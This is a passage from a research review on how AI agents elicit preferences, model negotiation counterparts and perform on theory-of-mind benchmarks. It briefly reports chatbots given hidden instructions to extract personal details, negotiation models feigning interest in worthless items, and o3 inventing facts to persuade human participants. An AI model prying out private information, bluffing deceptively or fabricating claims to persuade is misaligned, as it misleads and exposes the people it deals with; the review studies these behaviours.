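The agent missed the loan in the example because Cal didn't mention it. The agent could have pressed Mara about why Cal was being so careful with money. If she had told it about the loan, its recall would have risen from 2/3 to 3/3 for uncovering something that Cal wanted to keep private and that the agent didn't need to know to plan the trip.

A better test would count only the links that the task requires and that people are willing to share. With the loan excluded, the agent's recall is 2/2 because it found both remaining links, but its precision is still 2/3 because of the invented couple. The test could separately count any private links that the agent pried out of someone or passed on. Existing tests don't do all of this. AgentSense rewards characters for deducing private information, and SOTOPIA-TOM counts only disclosures as violations, so neither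 penalises an agent that presses a colleague for a secret and is refused.

People notice when an agent asks too much. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots had hidden instructions to collect personal details. The chatbot that collected the most was also the one participants felt asked for too much. It tended to ask several personal questions in quick succession, and one participant asked it why it had so many questions. A score based only on the information obtained would have ranked this chatbot first despite the participants' reactions.

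Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model to ask about missing details, warn that the same skill could be used to extract personal information that a task doesn't need. Their training rewards the model only for details that the final answer requires. They also recommend that developers limit what the model may ask for, audit questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline. But these measures mainly protect the person answering, and Cal can't decline a question that the agent asks Mara about him.

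Whether the agent may use what Mara tells it depends on who else would find out. *AgentSocialBench* applies contextual integrity, the idea that a flow of information violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting. Mara might reasonably tell the agent about the loan so that it keeps Cal's costs down, but the agent would break her trust and Cal's by telling Ben. *EP-Mem* (2026) tests what an agent reveals to different contacts over 7 to 18 months of invented messages. Some sensitive events have cover stories, so the agent may also have to remember which version each person has heard.

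Saying too little can also hurt people. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had five agents arrange meetings. Each agent had a private calendar for the person it represented, and only that agent could see the penalty for moving each of that person's existing appointments. If an agent didn't reveal that a penalty was high, the others couldn't take it into account when deciding who should move an appointment.

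The results don't show a simple trade-off between privacy and cost. When costs varied, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little about its calendars but had the highest avoidable costs and divided the burden least evenly. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less, yet had the lowest avoidable costs and divided the burden most evenly. Both models scheduled about 77% of their meetings. DeepSeek V4 Pro revealed more than four times as much as Llama 4 Maverick and scheduled 84%.

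The agents in this test needed to share when someone was busy and how hard it would be to move the appointment, but never what the appointment was for. An elicitation agent can make the same distinction by asking Cal privately, "Is there anyone you'd rather not share a room with?" instead of "What's wrong between you and Ben?" If he doesn't want to answer, it should record that he declined, because recording "no preference" could put him in a room with Ben.

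## Inferring a counterpart's priorities in negotiation

Unlike an interviewer, Mara's agent can't count on honest answers when it asks the restaurant's manager for a group discount. The manager has reason to overstate the restaurant's costs, stay vague about how empty the dining room will be, and pretend to care about things he would happily give away. But he also has to make offers, and these give evidence of his priorities. If he lowers his price three times but never moves the booking from six o'clock, then whatever he says, the early start probably matters to him a great deal.

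The agent uses both the manager's words and his offers to build a partner model, an estimate of what he wants, knows and will accept. This model helps with what *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, calls value creation and value claiming. Creating value means finding terms that leave more for the two sides to share, which requires knowing the manager's priorities. To claim value, or get a larger share, the agent needs to know his reservation value, the worst deal he would still accept.

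### How trading creates value

Suppose Mara and the manager have to agree on a price and a starting time. A low price is worth 70 points to Mara and an eight o'clock start is worth 30. A high price is worth 30 points to the manager and a six o'clock start is worth 70, because his tables are empty until eight.

They could meet halfway on both, with a mid-range price and a seven o'clock start. Mara would get half of 70 plus half of 30, or 50, and the manager would also get 50. If Mara instead comes at six in return for the low price, each of them gets 70.

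A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such deals. Meeting halfway is not on the frontier, because the trade is better for both sides. A Pareto-optimal deal can be very unfair. For example, a low price with an eight o'clock start is on the frontier, although it gives Mara 100 points and the manager nothing. If price is the only issue, every price is on the frontier, because any change helps one side and hurts the other.

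Some issues are compatible, meaning both sides want the same outcome. Mara wants the back room because it is quiet, and the manager wants to put a large group there, away from his other customers. They should agree at once, but if Mara's agent assumes the manager wants to keep the room free, it may offer to pay extra for it or give it up in exchange for something else.

### Negotiations between people

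Researchers first studied these problems in conversations between people. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person knew what the items were worth to them but not to the other person. The pairs agreed 80.1% of the time, and 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal. The researchers then trained small neural networks to negotiate. Some feigned interest in an item that was worth nothing to them so they could later give it up as a concession. A counterpart that believed them would have recorded a preference that didn't exist.

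The items had no meaning beyond their points, so people mostly just exchanged offers. To get richer conversations, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *CaSiNo*, had people play campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each package was worth 5, 4 or 3 points, depending on the person's priorities. Two people with the same priorities could get at most 36 points between them. If their priorities were reversed, they could get up to 42, because each could take all of their favourite item. The researchers labelled the messages in 396 of the 1,030 conversations. In these, pairs got more points in total when there was more to gain from trading. But people tried to find out what the other person wanted in only 377 of their 4,615 messages (8%), even though a training video had encouraged them to discuss preferences.

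*NegotiationToM* (Chan, Cheng et al., 2024) tested language models on 395 of the campsite conversations. After each round, the model had to name each person's high, medium and low priority, or say that the conversation hadn't revealed it yet. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) got all three right 63.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% for graduate students. It was right throughout a conversation 17.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the students. The models often named an item at random when there wasn't enough evidence to choose one. The wording of the question also greatly affected the results. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 scored 62.8% when a single question asked about the three priorities, but 20.1% when it had to rank them.

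The test scored models against what human annotators understood from each conversation, not against the priorities the participants had been assigned. In one conversation, a camper said he really needed food, but then insisted on taking all three packages of firewood and only one of food. The annotators moved firewood to the top of his list. This was probably sensible, but if someone bluffed well enough to fool the annotators, a model would have to give the same wrong answer to be marked right. The models only read the conversations, so the test doesn't show whether they would have asked useful questions.

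### Learning from offers

Programs can estimate priorities from offers without understanding any words. A common method assumes that people begin near their ideal deal and give way first on what matters least to them. Whenever an issue stays the same from one offer to the next, the program increases that issue's estimated weight:

new score = old score + (1 − share of the time that has passed)

Each issue's weight is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Holding firm early counts for more than holding firm near the deadline. In the restaurant example, the starting time would gain weight with every offer, but the price would not.

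*Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) compared this rule and a refinement of it with eight language models, using 60 negotiations between programs on subjects such as cars and holidays. Each method estimated a negotiator's weights from its offers, and the researchers used the estimates to rank every possible deal. They concluded that the language models generally did better than the older methods. In four of the five subjects, the best model for the subject beat the simple rule, but which model was best varied. Averaged over all five, the simple rule and the best language model, o4-mini, both had a Kendall's tau of 0.59. The negotiating programs conceded gradually, as the rule assumes, so the rule may do worse with people.

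Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combined words and offers. Their program starts with a list of possible profiles, as in the Bayesian methods for choosing questions. GPT-4.1 reduces each message to a simple claim, such as "prefers an early start", and the program assumes that people are more likely to mention what matters to them:

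chance of stating a preference for an issue = weight of that issue / sum of all weights

Suppose Mara's agent thinks the manager is equally likely to give price 30 points and starting time 70, or the reverse. He says that the starting time is important. The chance of this remark is 0.7 under the first profile and 0.3 under the second, so the agent becomes 70% confident that time matters more to him. If he then makes an offer that is twice as likely under the first profile as under the second, the agent's confidence rises to 82%. But if he was bluffing about the time, his remark has pushed the agent towards the wrong profile. Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could give less weight to what someone says when it doesn't match their offers.

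The method was tested on a six-party negotiation about building a sports facility, with 500 runs for each version. All six parties agreed in 62% of runs when every agent estimated the others' priorities from both words and offers, in 56% when they used only offers, and in 37% when they made no explicit estimates.

### Agreement without understanding

In *Mind or Message?* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested how good negotiating agents' deals were and how well the agents understood each other. They wrote 40 scenarios with five issues each. In every scenario, the two sides wanted the same outcome on one issue and opposite outcomes on another that mattered equally to both. The two sides never had the same top priority. Agents from two model families then held 160 negotiations.

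Afterwards, the researchers kept the transcripts fixed and had a language model read each one from one negotiator's position. The model reported the counterpart's top priority, full ranking, weights and reservation value, and how confident it was. The researchers did this 2,880 times, changing one detail at a time to see what affected the answers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Negotiations that ended in agreement | 96.2% |
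| Deals on the Pareto frontier | 0.7% |
| Available joint value left unclaimed | 20.5% |
| Deals that missed the best option on the compatible issue | 76.6% |
| Counterpart's top priority identified | 51.2% (20% by chance) |
| Kendall's tau for the inferred ranking | 0.491 |
| Average confidence when right about the top priority | 0.54 |
| Average confidence when wrong about the top priority | 0.52 |

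Only one of the agents' 154 deals was on the Pareto frontier, although the agents were polite and cooperative and a person reading the transcripts would have had little reason to suspect a problem. Deals drawn at random from all those that both sides would accept were as likely as the agents' deals to be on the frontier and to get the compatible issue right.

The 0.7% figure makes the agents look worse than they were, because a deal that wastes a single point is not on the frontier. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) counted deals within a small margin of the frontier as reaching it, and found that a Claude model did so in 21.2% of tasks and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%. Its tasks were also different, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The 20.5% of joint value left unclaimed is a better measure of how much the two sides lost.

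The partner models were mediocre but had some value. They put about three-quarters of the pairs of issues in the right order (tau = 0.491). The reader also identified the top priority far more often than chance, but its confidence did not indicate when it was right.

### Projecting one's own priorities

To find out where the mistakes came from, Li, Chen and colleagues changed only the reader's own payoffs, giving it priorities like its counterpart's in one version and opposite priorities in another. The counterpart's words and offers were identical, so a reader that relied on them should have given the same answer both times. Instead, the reader identified the counterpart's top priority 15 percentage points more often when its own priorities were similar. The effect was between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of model and side.

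This mistake is called projection. If Mara's agent knows that price matters most to her, it may conclude that price also matters most to the manager, and so overlook the trade that would give each of them 70 points. Chawla and colleagues cite earlier research in which human negotiators did something similar: they wrongly assumed the other side shared their priorities and settled for worse deals as a result.

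One's own priorities can be a reasonable first guess about a stranger's, especially when there is little evidence. But if the two sides in a test usually want the same things, an agent that assumes its counterpart shares its priorities will score well without having learned anything. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar and opposite priorities. They also suggest having the agent write down a hypothesis about its counterpart before it sees its own payoffs, but they have not tested this.

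The counterpart's tone and seniority mattered less. When the researchers rewrote the counterpart's messages in a more assertive tone, the reader identified the top priority 52.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for an accommodating tone. Describing the counterpart as senior or junior made no difference to this rate. But the reader estimated that a senior counterpart would hold out for a deal 1.1 points better, even though the label was unrelated to the counterpart's real limit. Mara's agent might therefore give up too early if it learned that it was dealing with the restaurant's owner.

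The researchers also put the reader in the position of one negotiator and asked what the counterpart believed that negotiator's top priority was. The answer matched the counterpart's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues conclude that agents keep track of the conversation much better than they understand the mind behind it. Part of the match may have a simpler explanation. The same model gave both sets of answers, and its two readings of one transcript are likely to agree even when both are wrong.

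Relying on one reader also limits the other findings about partner models, since a different model might project less. A model's reports when questioned may not reflect what guided its moves during the negotiation. The finding that models reached poor deals doesn't depend on these reports, but it comes from artificial scenarios with neat point values and only two parties.

### Sellers who never test the price

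When price is the only issue, the agent mainly needs to know the other side's limit. In the *PrefBench* test (Lei, 2026), language models tried to sell packages of optional features for a Mercedes to simulated buyers. The seller knew what the package cost and a few facts about the buyer, such as age band, income band and main use for the car, but not how much the buyer would pay. In each of up to five rounds, the seller could name a price, accept a counter-offer or walk away.

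Lei compared three models with two other sellers. One mostly named random prices. The other followed a rule, opening at about 2.2 times the list price of the options and coming down steadily, but never below 1.1 times the list price. Each seller met the same 7,500 buyers. The average profit counts a failed negotiation as zero.

| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 72.7% | $14,774 |
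| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.0% | $6,749 |
| Random prices | 57.7% | $6,572 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | $4,514 |

The models closed nearly every deal, but two of them earned less than the random seller. At least 98% of each model's negotiations ended in the first round, because the opening price was so low that the buyer took it.

A seller can learn about a buyer's limit from the response to an offer, but these sellers chose uninformative offers. Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000, $20,000 or $25,000. The response to a $10,000 offer yields no information because every such buyer would accept, while the response to a $20,000 offer yields 1 bit because half of them would. A buyer who refuses may walk away, but the simple rule earned far more despite losing over a quarter of its buyers.

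Explaining the task in more detail made DeepSeek V4 Flash even more cautious, and its average profit fell to $4,143. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which reasoned step by step, closed 99 of its 100 negotiations and never went beyond the first round.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The simple rule did well because these simulated buyers would often pay more than the list price, which a seller with ordinary ideas about car prices wouldn't expect. Still, the models had five rounds to find this out and rarely used more than one. The study also had no oracle condition in which the models knew the buyer's limit, so the results don't show how much they would have earned with that information.

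### Poor deals despite known preferences

An agent can get a poor deal even when it knows exactly what its user wants. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in 2026, starts by giving the agent the most its user would pay in the shopping tasks and a score for how much the user likes each time slot in the calendar tasks. Gemini 3 Flash always plays the other side, which has opposing interests.

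The main score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its user. Suppose Mara would pay up to £30 a head and the manager would accept as little as £24. Her agent would score 1 for agreeing to £24, 0 for £30, and 1/6 (about 0.17) for £29.

GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash completed nearly all the tasks. In shopping, however, they scored at or near zero, meaning their users paid almost as much as they were willing to. The models did better with calendars. Instructions to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped GPT-5.4 the most, raising its score by 0.21 for calendars and 0.12 for shopping, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

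Microsoft also compared each agent's steps with those of a sensible negotiator, who would gather information, open with a favourable proposal and concede only when better options had run out. In 95% of its shopping tasks, GPT-4.1 neither took these steps nor got a good price. The other three models took most of the steps in roughly 90% of their shopping tasks and still got a poor price. A lack of information about their users did not cause these failures, but the agents didn't know the seller's limit, so a poor understanding of the seller could still be part of the explanation.

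*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested that explanation by telling agents what the other side wanted. Qwen3-235B played both the buyer and the seller of a car, negotiating ten terms that included price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one or both sides received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. On the scale below, 0 is the worst deal a side would accept and 1 is its ideal.

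| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The seller's result seems to have got worse, although the drop is small enough to be chance. The agents had understood the information, because they mentioned the right priorities early in their written reasoning. But the seller used it to please the buyer, without asking for much in return. It often gave up its preferred model or interior without getting a higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

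Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to state, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. When each agent knew the other's priorities, this requirement raised the failure rate of negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not bring the deals closer to the Pareto frontier. Each proposal made sense by itself, but the agents did not build on each other's.

Training can improve the way an agent bargains without giving it any new information. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes a small model that scheduled a meeting in 92% of calendar negotiations but got its user's favourite slot in only 16% and a slot worth nothing to the user in 63%. Further training on such negotiations taught it to turn down poor slots and propose better ones.

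### What a negotiation score reveals about elicitation

A poor deal is weak evidence that an agent misread its counterpart, and even large differences in how accurately agents estimate what others want may barely affect the deals. In the sports facility negotiation, Konishi and colleagues compared three ways for the lead negotiator to estimate what the other five parties wanted. When it used words and offers, the average squared error was 159 and all six parties agreed in 46% of runs. When GPT-4.1 guessed the scores directly, the error was 163 and all six agreed in 40% of runs. When the negotiator used only offers, the error rose to 189, but all six still agreed in 45% of runs.

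Li, Chen and colleagues found a similarly weak connection when they split their negotiations in half by the accuracy of the partner models. Agents in the more accurate half wasted 20.0% of the available value, compared with 21.3% in the less accurate half. They also got the compatible issue right more often, in 26.7% of deals compared with 18.8%, which makes sense because they only have to notice that they want the same thing. But with about 77 deals in each half, this difference could be due to chance.

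A good deal can be equally misleading, because the counterpart may have been generous or happened to open with an excellent offer. When few deals are possible, such as when two people divide six or seven books, hats and balls, an agent can also reach the frontier by luck. Comparing the deal with random acceptable ones shows how much credit the agent deserves, but doesn't separate understanding from bargaining skill.

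To measure how well an agent elicits priorities, a researcher has to ask the agent what it thinks its counterpart's priorities are and score the answer, preferably using counterparts whose priorities differ from the agent's own. The deals also help measure elicitation when they can be compared with an oracle condition. In the car negotiations, telling both sides each other's priorities reduced the average distance from the Pareto frontier by a little over a third, from 0.084 to 0.053. The agents received only a rough ranking, so exact weights might have helped more. Most of the distance remained even with the ranking, so learning the same ranking through better questions would not have removed it.

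## What theory-of-mind tests do and do not show

An agent that bargains with a restaurant manager or plans a trip for three friends has to work out what other people know and want. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and often test it in children with a story. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and then Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that the marble has moved.

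In most theory-of-mind tests for language models, the model reads a passage and says who believes what. The instructions for ToMBench, a common test, require the model to reply with a single letter and nothing else (*Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The model can't question the characters, and doesn't need to, because the passage contains all the evidence. But when an agent interviews someone about their preferences, most of the evidence doesn't exist until the agent asks for it.

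A model can also pass without considering beliefs, because the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer for Sally. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that models may have seen many similar stories in training and may be responding to the familiar pattern.

To find out what someone wants, an agent has to draw conclusions from the evidence it has, notice what is missing, seek it, and act on what it learns. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) argues that a machine's theory of mind should include this search for new evidence. *Jev-ToM* (2026) distinguishes attributing a belief to someone from using that belief to predict or choose an action. A model may be able to do one but not the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, compares this gap to correctly predicting that an opponent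 will play rock and then playing scissors.

### A game in which the agent has to ask

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game called MindGames that can require all of these abilities. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the speed of AI development, safety and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target knows only five. The persuader can choose which effects to reveal but can't change them.

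Suppose the target likes public trust, dislikes fast development and doesn't care about safety. It gives a proposal 1 point for each effect it likes and subtracts 1 point for each it dislikes. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| What the target knows | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A slows development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
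| Also that C speeds it up | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything, including that B slows development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

In the second row, A and C tie, and the target keeps its earlier choice. The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and keep quiet about two others. If it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, its chance of winning is:

chance of winning = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

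The first part is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the chance that both useful facts then come up among the other seven. The result peaks at 7.5% with six facts. Moore and colleagues rounded this up to 10% as their benchmark for chance.

The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the revealed condition, but has to ask in the hidden condition. The target is a scripted program that answers such questions honestly but never volunteers anything. The persuader can send it up to eight messages. If the target liked fast development, for example, learning that option A slows development would make A less attractive to it.

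The 124 human participants won 29% of games in the hidden condition and 22% in the revealed condition, a difference that could be due to chance. The model o1-preview won 78% of its games in the revealed condition but far fewer in the hidden one, for which the paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports a rate 11 percentage points below the human rate, which would be 18%, but also 68 points below the model's own revealed rate, which would be 10%. On either figure, o1-preview did worse than people and did not reliably beat the benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models did badly in both conditions.

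People asked about everything they needed to know, both the target's knowledge and its preferences, in about 40% of games. The models did so in 0% to 23%. o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. The persuader can't take a fact back, so it may be too late to ask a question after revealing one. People's success rate rose from 0% after one message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, whereas the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

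To find out why the models failed, Moore and colleagues changed the instructions in the hidden condition. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about preferences did not help. After seeing an example of a well-played game, o1-preview won 60% of the time, up from about 20%. When it had to choose explicitly between asking and revealing at each turn, it won 80% of the time, about as often as in the revealed condition. GPT-4o and the Llama models also asked more under the new instructions, but won no more often.

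These variants had only 20 games each, but the differences for o1-preview are large. It seems able to ask useful questions and use the answers, but it rarely did so unless the rules pointed it towards asking. The weaker models also had trouble using the answers, so asking more questions didn't help them.

The human results are hard to interpret. Some people won every game and others won none, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many didn't fully understand the instructions. Since knowing the target's preferences did not help people, their main difficulty was probably working out which facts to reveal.

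### Persuading people without asking

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, February 2026) followed up by testing OpenAI's o3 against scripted and human targets. The first experiment repeated the original game with o3, using the earlier human results for comparison. In the second, people played the target with preferences the researchers assigned, and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the third, the targets kept their own preferences, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The last two columns of the table show averages per game in the hidden condition.

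| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed | Questions asked | Facts revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted program | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Scripted program | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People, assigned preferences | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People, assigned preferences | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People, own preferences | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
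| People, own preferences | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |

o3 beat the human persuaders in the revealed condition when the targets were human. Its smaller leads in the hidden condition could be due to chance, and the 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

Against the scripted target, o3 failed even though it asked almost five questions per game. One published conversation suggests that part of the problem was asking too late. o3 opened by saying that proposal A would speed up AI development and raise public trust, but didn't ask whether the target liked these effects until its fourth message. The target disliked both. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, which made no difference because effects in this game don't have sizes.

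People were easier to persuade than the scripted target, partly because they often volunteered what they thought, which made the hidden condition more like the revealed one. They could also switch to the persuader's choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas the scripted target always kept its earlier choice. In the example above, a person might have switched to A after hearing just one fact.

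People also respond to arguments that have nothing to do with the facts in the game. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise or lower things like energy production and the health of marine ecosystems. When one person asked o3 how an ocean energy proposal would help marine life, o3 made up details, saying that the turbines would act as artificial reefs and that 2% of the revenue would go towards restoring kelp and coral. The person eventually chose o3's proposal.

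To see how much depended on choosing the right facts, Moore and colleagues worked out what the scripted target would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the second experiment's hidden condition, o3 persuaded 51% of people but would have persuaded the scripted target only 2% of the time. For human persuaders, the figures were 34% and 2%. Human targets in that experiment almost never chose worse than the scripted target would have, and they chose better in 19% of games, so the people who changed their minds weren't being foolish.

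### Does the title's conclusion follow?

Moore and colleagues use "planning theory of mind" to mean understanding how someone's beliefs and desires cause their choices, and using this to plan how to change those choices. The title therefore makes a claim about results, that models persuade people, and a claim about how they do it.

The claim about results has good support, since o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders. It is less clear how much of this success o3 caused. The 7.5% benchmark applies to random facts and a scripted target, and the study had no control group who talked to someone with nothing useful to say, so some targets might have changed their minds anyway. The researchers also dropped about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third, because the targets' first choices didn't match their preferences. But o3's lead in the revealed condition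 remained when these games were included.

The claim about method is weaker. o3 asked few questions, but it could have inferred its targets' preferences from what they volunteered. The comparison with the scripted target shows that o3 rarely chose the ideal facts, but the human persuaders rarely did either. If this means that o3 persuaded people without planning theory of mind, then so did the humans. Moore and colleagues largely accept this, and suggest that people use the ability only when a situation demands it.

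It remains unclear whether o3 has the ability at all. The main evidence that it doesn't is its 6% success rate against the scripted target, but Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this could also reflect limits in planning or memory, or a poor fit with such an uncooperative partner. o1-preview reached 80% when it had to choose between asking and revealing, which suggests that the older model lacked the habit more than the ability. Moore and colleagues did not report this variant for o3.

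The results do support the narrower conclusion that o3 persuaded people without first asking what they wanted. This matters for testing elicitation agents. If Mara's agent gets Cal to agree to a fish restaurant, that doesn't show the agent knows what he likes to eat.

### Keeping track of who knows what

Understanding a group chat requires keeping track of what each person has heard. In 2023, Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published FANToM, a test of this skill. People join and leave a conversation while others talk, and the model, which sees the whole conversation, answers questions about what each person believes and who knows a particular fact. On the strictest measure, a model has to answer every question about the same piece of information correctly. GPT-4, the best model at the time, did this 12.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for graduate students.

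In a 2026 rerun, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The comparison with 2023 is approximate because the rerun used only 174 of the original 870 sets of questions, and a language model graded the answers instead of the original text-matching rules. Still, the improvement is so large that these changes probably don't explain it.

The newer models were better at choosing between two statements of what someone believed than at listing everyone who knew something. In one conversation, Josue talked about volunteering in a village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joined. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that Nathaniel knew about it. GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake in another conversation, leaving out someone who had been present because he hadn't explicitly confirmed what he had learned.

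Some of the remaining gap comes from the test. In one conversation, Collin describes a family tradition to Elena, who then leaves. When Nina arrives, he greets her as Elena. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know about the tradition, but if he has mistaken her for Elena, he would think she does.

The first kind of mistake could easily affect Mara's group. If Ben writes "no early starts" before Cal joins the chat, an agent might take Cal's silence as agreement even though Cal doesn't know about the rule. Better belief tracking would prevent this, but the agent would still have to ask Cal when he likes to get up.

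Rocca and colleagues tested whether models can act on what another player doesn't know. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one is a baker, the other a farmer, and the words are "oven", "tractor", "wheat" and "time". If both know each other's profession, "wheat" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If the baker knows about the farmer but the farmer doesn't know about the baker, both should choose "tractor". If neither knows about the other, both should choose "time", an ordinary word that favours neither profession.

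Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time in the first two situations. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless instructed to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models, which were smaller, succeeded only 20–30% of the time when one player knew more than the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly all failures involved a player choosing a word because of its own profession. Models in *Mind or Message?* projected in a similar way, assuming that their counterparts shared their priorities. In ordinary conversation, though, a player could avoid this problem by asking what the other does.

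### Changing beliefs by acting

In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues at Cambridge, Prolific and Google published *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, which tests models through actions instead of conversation. The models move people and objects between rooms so that certain people end up with certain beliefs. For example, a model might have to make Olivia believe that a laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria and then move the laptop to reception.

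GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. It outperformed them on the 440 tasks that required at least one false belief and did about as well as they did on the other 160.

Slater and colleagues also turned each task into an ordinary reading test, with a story that ended in the same situation and questions about who believed what. The table shows results for the false-belief tasks, leaving out two older Claude Haiku models that almost never succeeded when they had to act.

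| Participant | All questions answered correctly | Beliefs produced by acting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| People | not tested | 55% |

The reading test would have ranked these models in almost the reverse order. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the most questions correctly but did worst of the four at producing the beliefs. Even within a single model, the reading score was a poor guide to success on individual tasks. GPT-5 succeeded by acting in 82% of the tasks where it had answered the questions correctly and in 73% of those where it had made a mistake. The link was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which succeeded in 52% and 31% of these tasks, respectively.

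The comparison between people and models needs some caution. The 40 human participants, recruited through Prolific, had passed two practice tasks. They dragged pictures around a screen, while the models worked with text. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a wedding reception.

This task can show that a model is able to plan around other people's beliefs, which an agent also needs to do after it has learned what they want. But GPT-5 beating people at it is not evidence that GPT-5 is good at elicitation, because the model starts with complete information and has no preferences to discover. The characters also always go where the model sends them and believe exactly what they have seen.

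### Do high scores go with good questions?

The table shows what a participant has to do in each test.

| Test | Infer from evidence | Seek evidence | Act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally's marble | yes | no | no |
| FANToM | yes | no | no |
| Matching words | yes | no | yes |
| Moving people and objects | yes | no | yes |
| MindGames, revealed | yes | no | yes |
| MindGames, hidden, scripted target | yes | yes | yes |
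| MindGames, hidden, human target | yes | optional | yes |

Only the hidden version of MindGames with a scripted target requires the agent to ask questions, and the same model could do very well in the revealed version and very badly in the hidden one. High scores on the other tests are therefore weak evidence that an agent will ask Mara what she wants.

No study seems to have measured whether models with higher theory-of-mind scores are also better at elicitation. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) scores the same models on theory of mind and on personalising their replies, but both sets of tests supply the relevant information in advance.

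The closest evidence comes from *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The study took four methods that raise scores on existing theory-of-mind tests, two based on instructions and two on further training, and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. The models then helped simulated users answer exam questions, edit documents and write code. None of the methods produced a statistically significant improvement. On the exam questions, the largest overall gain was 0.25 percentage points, and one version of Llama lost 1.76 points.

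The methods did help GPT-4o in counselling conversations, where graders scored qualities such as empathy. When 100 people compared the models' replies in similar conversations, the gains were often too small for them to notice. None of these measures shows whether the models asked better questions.

*Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on predictions of what others were thinking often gained more new information in role-playing conversations. However, language models judged how much the agents had learned, and GPT-4 was unreliable at this in the original SOTOPIA study. In SOTOPIA-TOM, GPT-4o's questions improved more with notes on its own plans than with notes on other people's beliefs. Understanding others may therefore help an agent use information without making it much more likely to ask for it.

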